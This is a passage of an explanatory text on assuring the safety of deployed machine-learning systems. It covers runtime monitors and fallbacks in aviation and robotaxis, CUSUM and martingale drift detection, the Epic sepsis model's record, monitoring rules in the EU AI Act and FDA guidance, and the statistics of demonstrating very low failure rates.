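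Boeing later demonstrated machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with EASA to establish what regulators should require (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann at NASA extended their analysis methods to a similar camera network for uncrewed aircraft.

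Cofer (2023) reports a formal check of another Boeing network, designed to avoid mid-air collisions. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Run-time assurance has to catch this kind of unexpected behaviour.

### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best-known system of this type in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects against mistakes by pilots. It is fitted to American F-16 fighters, whose pilots can lose consciousness or their sense of direction in hard turns. It predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and speed, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of escape, the system takes control, rolls the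 wings level and pulls up. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, takes one second to react and roll, and then curves upwards with a net acceleration of 4 g. It loses 100 m of height in the first second and about 140 m in the pull-up, so the system has to act at least 240 m above flat ground. An extra margin of 100 m would protect against errors in the map, but the system would then also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

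The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, probably because its page is more recent. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. That estimate comes from the system's developer, and the count of saves does not show what share of dangerous dives the system missed.

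*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers ranked preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who cannot fly a low-level mission because of false alarms has a reason to switch the system off. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, also requires that the system activate only when necessary. After 2010, engineers adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres, height margins and pilot controls to reduce nuisance activations while extending the protection (Edwards Air Force Base).

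Auto GCAS has two advantages that most monitors for trained models lack. The ground does not move, so a stored map can replace a learned detector, and there is nearly always empty sky above a diving aircraft for it to climb into.

### When a safe fallback exists

| Fallback | What it needs | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a car | Brakes and a place where a stationary car is not a danger | In a motorway lane, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing |
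| Going around instead of landing | Power, fuel, a clear path for the climb and working flight instruments | With little fuel, or if the same fog covers every runway within reach |
| Ordinary clinical practice | Enough staff, equipment and skill | On a shift staffed on the assumption that the model works |

A car that has stopped in the right place can often stay there safely for hours. An aircraft that abandons a landing and goes around only gains time, because it still has to land. If low sun kept the detector from finding the runway, the next attempt may succeed from another direction. If the detector itself has failed, the crew need another way to find the runway.

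Whether a fallback is available affects how often a model can be allowed to give no answer. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) give an illustrative hazard analysis for an automated approach. They allow the system to miss the runway in 1 approach in 10,000, but to lose the aircraft's heading in only 1 in a billion. This is plausibly because an aircraft can abandon the approach without detecting the runway, but needs its heading to do so safely.

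In a hospital, returning to ordinary practice can take much longer than a go-around. Suppose a department reads all 200 of its daily scans with a model but only 150 without it. If the model fails for four days, 200 scans will be waiting, and some may be urgent. A hospital can prepare by keeping a rule for finding urgent cases without the model.

Staff can also lose skills they no longer use. Suppose radiologists found 90 per cent of tumours before the hospital introduced the model, but after years of relying on it they find only 80 per cent without help. The fallback would then miss twice as many tumours as the hospital would expect from its old records. The hospital could schedule regular sessions without the model to maintain and measure these skills, but patients in those sessions would lose whatever benefit the model provides. Even a little practice may help, as it did in the takeover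 experiments.

### When fallbacks fail together

A fallback is useless if whatever disables the model also disables the fallback. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend to aviation regulators that conditions that make a function fail should not affect its monitor. They also recommend verifying the fallback from every state in which the monitor might start it.

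The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a shared dependence of this kind. A substation fire left nearly a third of the city without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a junction where every driver has to stop and take turns. Sometimes they also send a request to a remote worker and wait for confirmation that it is safe to proceed.

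Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, this account:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
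| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park or recall the cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on, and staff or others had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

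City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, lists at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The authority also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably Waymo's count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

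Stopping kept each car from entering a junction wrongly, but the cars then relied on remote workers shared by the whole fleet. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About eight would need help at once, and 20 workers would be enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If a power cut made 10 per cent of the cars ask at once, 83 would need help and most would have to wait. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car.

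Other fallbacks depended on the same electricity and streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Some robotaxis blocked others, so recovery crews might have had to move cars in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, warned that coordinating this is difficult if the operator treats each car separately.

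Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars (Fortune (2025)). The timeline partly supports him, because the service continued for almost an hour after requests surged. But the cars' software generated those requests, so the cars' design and the fleet's management both contributed.

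Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which lets the company suspend service sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Reducing the requests saves time but removes a check on the cars' judgement, so it is safe only if the cars were nearly always right when they asked.

The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures during major disruptions, before deciding whether to let it expand its service. Commission staff approved the expansion on 14 August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the power cut in objecting that stalled cars could block its trams. Staff ruled that this was outside their review of passenger safety plans, because another state agency decides whether the cars are safe on public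 roads.

### Does a trustworthy fallback make the model unnecessary?

One objection to a fallback is that it cannot make the model safe unless engineers trust it, and if they trust it, they could use it all the time instead of the model. The taxiing demonstration seems to support this objection, since three conventional monitors already estimated the position the network was meant to estimate. Cofer himself asked whether monitors and fallbacks can be simpler to verify than the network.

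Defenders of run-time assurance reply that the fallback need only be safe for a short time. It only has to pull a fighter up or brake a car, not complete the mission or take the passengers home. Suppose a fallback fails once in 1,000 hours of use, which is far too often for it to drive a car all the time. If the car needs it once in 1,000 hours of driving, for ten seconds each time, its failures add only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of driving, which is within the budget of 10⁻⁸ in the lane-keeping example.

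However, this calculation assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail when the car needs it than at any other time. If the cause of the switch also disables the fallback in 1 case in 100, the risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the budget. Using the fallback only briefly does not reduce this risk, because it has already failed by the time the car switches to it.

The defenders also claim that engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument, because the argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, argues that this is not always true, and that it fails under a widely used method of certification. For instance, a monitor's miss rate measured on one network's mistakes may not apply to the mistakes of the network that replaces it.

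Automatic switching works best when a simple measurement, such as height above mapped ground, is enough to trigger the fallback. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has to detect whether a pedestrian is there, which is the same problem the model was built to solve. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex architecture to perception and favours different algorithms or sensors for the safety part, so that it shares fewer failures with the model. A radar that stops the car for any solid object ahead doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, but it may also stop the car for a harmless metal sign.

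## Detecting slow deterioration after deployment

Runtime monitors and fallbacks handle one output at a time, but a model can deteriorate so slowly that no single output looks unusual and the rise in errors shows only across many cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example from intensive care, where a model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 100 typical patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance. A doctor who treats a few patients at a time would probably not notice the change.

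Slow deterioration raises the integrity risk even if the runtime monitor works as well as before. In the lane-keeping example, the errors that the monitor was allowed to miss already used up the whole risk budget, so the risk would be twice the budget if dangerous errors became twice as common.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It needs the correct answer, called a label, for each case it counts. Engineers choose the normal error rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that they want to detect, and then follow four steps:

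1. Start a score at zero.
2. After each labelled case, add ln(p₁/p₀) if the model was wrong, or ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is negative, if it was right.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

A score designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.693 for each error and subtracts 0.0102 for each correct answer. At the normal 1 per cent rate, it falls by an average of 0.31 per 100 cases and keeps returning to zero. At 2 per cent, it rises by an average of 0.39 per 100 cases. The score resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so years of good results cannot hide a later decline.

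The test's performance is measured by the average number of cases between false alarms and the average delay from the change to its detection. A higher threshold increases both. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a threshold of h gives an average of at least eʰ cases before a false alarm. Engineers can therefore limit false alarms to one per million cases on average by setting h to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

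*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the approximate delay for an average of γ cases between false alarms:

delay ≈ ln γ / D,

where D is the average gain in the score per case after the change. For error rates,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)].

| Rise in error rate | Average gain, D | Labelled cases needed | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
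| 1 to 2 per cent | 0.0039 | about 3,500 | 71 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.00014 | about 98,000 | 10 |

A hospital with 100 labelled cases a day would detect the first change in about five weeks and the second in 2.7 years.

These figures are first-order approximations. They omit terms that matter less as γ grows but still matter at one false alarm per million cases. The threshold of 13.8 is also cautious, since eʰ is only a minimum. A more detailed calculation suggests that thresholds tuned to exactly one false alarm per million cases would detect the changes after roughly 1,800 and 25,000 cases. Engineers normally use simulation to set the threshold for a real system.

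A better test could not remove this delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reports that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. Later work extended the proof to any allowed false alarm rate. Both results assume independent cases and known error rates before and after the change. Even the shorter delay of 25,000 cases would include two or three errors at the new rate. CUSUM therefore cannot warn about a dangerous output within the time to alert, but it can show that the error rate assumed in the safety argument no longer holds.

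Another version of the test works on measurements such as the brightness of scans. It adds up how far each value exceeds the normal mean plus a small allowance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) lists half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common alarm threshold. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a test in both directions with those settings gives a false alarm about every 170 readings, which is far too often for a model that processes thousands of scans a day.

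*KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor a measure of fairness between two groups of patients. In a small test, CUSUM detected four of six artificial changes at every threshold. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations increased the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 time windows. In a larger test with 48 runs, it missed at least one change at every threshold. The average delay leaves out missed changes, so it makes a strict threshold look better than it is.

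CUSUM can also monitor a model's detection rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model detects, as in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025). Only patients who have the disease count towards this test. If the detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the same formula gives about 310 cancers needed to detect the fall. If one woman in 200 at screening has cancer, the hospital must screen about 62,000 women, and that many in each group it monitors separately.

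### Late and missing labels

Late labels add directly to the delay. If a hospital learns each patient's outcome after 90 days, the five weeks in the example become four months. Missing labels can also hide errors. If the model fails to flag a patient, that patient may never get the test that would have revealed the disease, and the hospital will then record the model's answer as correct.

Many operators monitor a model's inputs as a substitute for its accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025). Input data arrive immediately, but a change in them may do no harm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), a study of chest images, found that a high drift score was a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. Performance on some findings improved while the score was high.

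The right response also depends on the cause. The average age in a hospital's data might fall because the hospital opened a maternity ward, or because a software update began recording missing ages as zero. The first change may call for retraining the model, and the second for repairing the software. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces each kind of change on older, labelled data and measures how the model performs. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of the benefit from a repair.

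Other tests are designed to respond only to harmful changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead uses disagreement between models, and proves that its method detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change. Without labels, however, an operator cannot check whether such assumptions still hold.

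A few labels can help a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to supply provisional labels and correct them with a small number of true ones:

estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled cases + (true error − provisional error) on labelled cases.

Suppose the monitored model is wrong on 8 per cent of the unlabelled cases and 7 per cent of the labelled ones when judged by the provisional labels. If its true error rate on the labelled cases is 9 per cent, the correction adds 2 points to the unlabelled estimate, raising it to 10 per cent. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a chosen tolerance. Poor provisional labels make the bounds wider but never invalid.

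Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to pictures, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a method using only the labelled pictures did so at about step 800, so the unlabelled pictures cut the delay by about a fifth. A method using no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone.

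By default, these experiments allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a system that is expensive to withdraw. Because the test averages over all cases since deployment, it is also slow to detect deterioration in a model with a long good record. If a model is wrong on 1 per cent of its first 10,000 cases and on 2 per cent afterwards, its average error rate will take another 10,000 cases to reach 1.5 per cent, even with perfect labels.

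### Betting that the data have changed

A conformal test martingale applies the ranking idea behind conformal prediction to a continuous stream of cases. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a bet:

1. The monitor compares the model's error on a new case with its errors on earlier cases, and calculates the share p that are at least as large.
2. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
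3. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that p will be unusually small or unusually large.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches a chosen level c.

A bet on small values of p might multiply the money by 1 − (p − 0.5), which is 1.4 when p is 0.1 and 0.6 when p is 0.9. Fourteen consecutive cases with p = 0.1 would turn 1 unit into about 111. If the data have not changed, every bet is fair, and the probability of the money ever reaching c units is at most 1/c. An alarm level of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent, whereas CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average.

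The ordinary version raises an alarm for any change, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues' weighted version adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and bets only on what that adjustment doesn't explain. They give the example of a hypothetical sepsis model that uses only age. A moderate shift towards young adults is harmless, because the training data contain many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. A shift towards patients much older than those in the training data triggers an alarm. A new microbe that makes children severely ill also triggers one, even though the patients' ages stay the same.

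A second bettor, who sees only the inputs, helps distinguish the two harmful cases. If both bettors' results point to a change, the model may be receiving unfamiliar patients. If only the first bettor wins, the relationship between age and sepsis has probably changed. The first bettor still needs the true outcomes, so late labels delay this test too. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory requires. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected this and say it does not affect their experimental results.

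### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It gave alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom about one in eight had sepsis.

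Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about which patients to label as having sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A model's error rate on the same patients can therefore change with the definition of sepsis, so a hospital has to choose a definition before it can monitor that rate.

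The model may have performed this badly at Michigan from the first day, so the poor result does not show that it had deteriorated. In that case, a CUSUM test that used this performance as its baseline would have raised no alarm. Monitoring for change only helps if an earlier test has shown that the model's initial performance is acceptable.

### The suspension in 2020

When the sepsis model issues an alert about a patient, a nurse or doctor has to act on it. A warning that the model's alerts may no longer be reliable has to reach someone who can repair the model or switch it off. In April 2020, the only warnings about the model at Michigan came from people.

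The University of Michigan suspended the alerts between three and four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19 went into hospital, because nurses had reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in Michigan's and three other health systems:

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
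|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9 per cent | 21 per cent |

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the Michigan committee that switched off the model, attributes the false alerts to distribution shift. COVID-19 also causes fever, so fever became a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. However, the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the number of alerts does not show that accuracy had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so more alerts might have been justified, although even correct ones could have been too many for the staff.

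A simple monitor could have detected the change sooner than the nurses did. The share of patients with alerts had reached 11 per cent by the second week. By the CUSUM formula, a rise from 9 to 11 per cent takes about 6,000 patient-days to detect, or six days in a hospital with 1,000 patients. That estimate wrongly treats each patient's days as independent, so the real test would need a higher threshold. The monitor would have needed no labels, but it could not have distinguished sicker patients from a failing model, so someone would still have had to examine patients' records.

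Michigan suspended the alerts without waiting to measure their accuracy, much as GPS operators learned to remove a suspect satellite before looking for the cause. Suspending a model is easier if ordinary care can replace it, as it could here.

### Later tests and version 2

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the first version of the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Some of its apparent skill may have come from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside studies.

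Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. When the researchers set the alert threshold in each health system to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

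The threshold that achieved this ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital could not safely copy another's setting. The test also excluded 30 per cent of the visits with sepsis at Michigan, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The second version is better, but by Epic's count more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

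### When alerts change the labels

A useful model can seem to deteriorate because people act on its alerts. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, and the model gives alerts for 60 of them. If prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60, the hospital records only 70 cases, of which the model detected 30. Its measured detection rate is then 43 per cent instead of 60. An engineer who trusted that figure might retrain or withdraw a model that was helping to prevent sepsis.

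*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulation. When alerts increased the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured detection rate differed from its true value by about 40 per cent, although the model had not changed. The paper corrects the figures by estimating how many patients would have become ill without the alerts. The correction worked well in the simulations, but it relies on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. It also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient, and Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

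Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 validation counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which helps turn a false alarm into a recorded case. The researchers found no clear change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. However, the old version had already been producing alerts at all four sites, so the comparison did not include a period without alerts.

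A hospital could avoid both problems by withholding alerts for a random sample of patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to defend once the alerts are part of normal care. Withholding alerts is easier before launch, when a hospital can record the model's scores without showing them to staff.

### Hospitals without reference stations

Hospitals and car fleets rarely have anything like navigation's reference stations, which can measure the true error directly. A hospital can rerun a fixed set of old cases with agreed answers, which would reveal a faulty software update but not a change in the patients. A closer equivalent is to have experts review randomly chosen records without seeing the model's score. For a review of 20 records a day, the first-order formula gives a delay of about six months in detecting a rise in errors from 1 to 2 per cent, or three months with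 the tuned threshold.

A car fleet can sometimes label its camera images later. If a camera misses a pedestrian 80 m away but detects her at 20 m, the recording can be used to label the earlier images. This does not work for a pedestrian the car never detects, so the most dangerous errors may remain unlabelled.

Combining data from many sites collects labels faster, but it can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose 24 hospitals each provide 100 labelled cases a day. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent in all of them, a combined test detects the change in less than two days. If it doubles in only one, the combined rate rises to 1.04 per cent, and the test needs about 1.6 million cases, or nearly two years. A test on that hospital's data alone would take five weeks. Operators therefore need both combined and local tests, and must divide the permitted false alarms among them.

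A satellite with a faulty clock sends the same wrong time to every receiver, so one station's measurement is useful to distant users. A result from one hospital applies less readily to another, especially when each has trained its own version of the model. Thresholds in the 2026 validation varied widely, which illustrates this problem.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 72 requires the provider to include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Providers must also report serious incidents,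 normally within 15 days of learning of them.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act leaves the error rate, the false alarm limit and the detection delay to the provider's plan, so a provider could monitor regularly and still take years to detect a rare failure.

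Manufacturers can seek advance authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for planned changes to a device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but must follow the plan's conditions. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

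Such a plan can shorten the time between detecting deterioration and installing a better model. After each update, however, engineers have to measure the retrained model's error rate before they can restart a CUSUM test. When the error rate is very low, this measurement may not finish before the next update.

*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan that calls for a review every three months and requires a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the disease shifts by more than 10 per cent. Those triggers are clear, but with quarterly reviews, the surge of alerts in 2020 could have gone unnoticed for weeks. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for monitoring after deployment.

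## Showing that the failure rate is low enough

A CUSUM test can only detect a rise above an error rate that engineers already know. That rate is hard to establish for a system that may fail dangerously only once in ten million uses, because nearly every test ends without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

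(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 5 million approaches (the APV-I figure) | 15 million approaches |
| 1 in 10 million trials | 30 million trials |
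| 10⁻⁸ per hour (the lane-keeping example) | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic failures of an airliner) | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

The number of cases in the APV-I row is three times the number of calibration cases that a conformal bound needs, because the rule of three also guards against the chance that a system that fails too often passes the test by luck.

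A system that only just meets its target will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million trials without a failure. That chance rises to 74 per cent if the failure rate is a tenth of the target, and to 97 per cent if it is a hundredth.

The trials also have to resemble real use. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), testers must draw the cases at random from the situations the system will meet, reproduce its surroundings accurately and judge every result correctly. The conditions of use must also stay similar after the trials.

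Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, expressed it as a prediction. If engineers start with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, and the system then runs for n hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another m hours without failing is

n/(n + m).

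When m = n, this probability is one half, so a system that has run perfectly for a year has only an even chance of another perfect year if we know nothing else about it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to airliners, where no catastrophic failure should occur in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of a type, which can be up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Showing even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

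In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined two ways to reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate. The first was extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, but this still took too much testing. The second was running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. This requires the programs to fail independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

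### Multiplying the model's rate by the monitor's

A system with a runtime monitor seems to offer an easier route. If the model produces a dangerous fault in 1 trial in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 fault in 10,000, the rate of unwarned faults is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

Demonstrating the fault rate takes 3,000 fault-free trials, or somewhat more if a few faults occur. Demonstrating the monitor's miss rate takes 30,000 faults with no misses. At one fault per 1,000 trials, 30,000 faults take 30 million trials to arise, the same number needed to test the whole system directly.

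Improving the model doesn't reduce the number of trials. If faults occur in only 1 trial in 10,000, the monitor can be allowed to miss 1 in 1,000 of them. Engineers then need only 3,000 faults to test the monitor, but collecting these again takes 30 million trials. In general, the number of trials is 3 divided by the product of the two rates, however the designers divide the risk between model and monitor. However, two claims each made with 95 per cent confidence may hold together with a confidence of only 90 per cent. Engineers who want 95 per cent for the product can make each claim at 97.5 per cent, which raises the 3 in the rule to 3.7.

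Testing takes far less time if engineers can inject faults instead of waiting for them to occur. Flying thirty million approaches of 150 seconds each would take 143 years. Running thirty thousand approaches with an injected fault would take 52 days in one simulator, or less with several in parallel.

However, the injected faults have to be like the natural ones. Suppose the engineers inject blurred pictures, missing pixels and misplaced runway corners, and the monitor catches them all. If 1 natural fault in 100 is of a kind they did not inject, and the monitor misses that kind, its true miss rate is 1 in 100. The system has an unwarned fault in 1 trial in 100,000, a hundred times the claimed rate. To support the claim by counting alone, the engineers would need to show that kinds they did not inject make up no more than 1 natural fault in 10,000. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 natural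 faults, all of kinds they injected, and so another 30 million trials.

Analysis can replace some of this counting. If a program stops an infusion pump above a fixed dose, a programmer can prove, without statistics, that it compares the dose with the limit correctly. The flow sensor may still be wrong, but hardware records can be used to estimate how often that happens. The runway calculation described earlier similarly derives the chance of a missed detection from geometry, although its fault rate is an assumption.

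A simple guard also permits a kind of multiplication that two failure rates do not. If the guard contains no design fault, it never fails through its design, so an unwarned error requires both a model error and a faulty guard:

P(unwarned error) ≤ P(model error) × P(guard contains a fault).

Whether the guard has a fault does not depend on the input, so a difficult input cannot make the two probabilities depend on each other. If the model errs in 1 trial in 1,000 and engineers accept a 1 per cent chance that the guard has a fault, multiplying the two gives a risk of at most 10⁻⁵. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard that can support this argument as "possibly perfect". Reaching 10⁻⁷ with this model would require the chance of a fault in the guard to be only 1 in 10,000, which seems hard to justify. A mistake in the shared hazard analysis would undermine both estimates.

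### Looking for rare failures

Simulation lets engineers search for failures instead of waiting for them. A search program changes the conditions of a run, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft, and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used this approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) to test a prototype that gives pilots instructions for avoiding collisions. Their search found more probable simulated near-collisions than random simulation did.

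Every failure found this way needs repair if the simulator is accurate enough for the failure to be real. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them. Its runs also cannot be counted as random trials, since the program deliberately chose unusual conditions.

Importance sampling restores the connection with real frequencies. The simulator produces difficult conditions more often than they occur, and the calculation then gives each failure a smaller weight:

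estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(x), summed over the runs that failed,

where w(x) is the real probability of condition x divided by its probability in the simulator.

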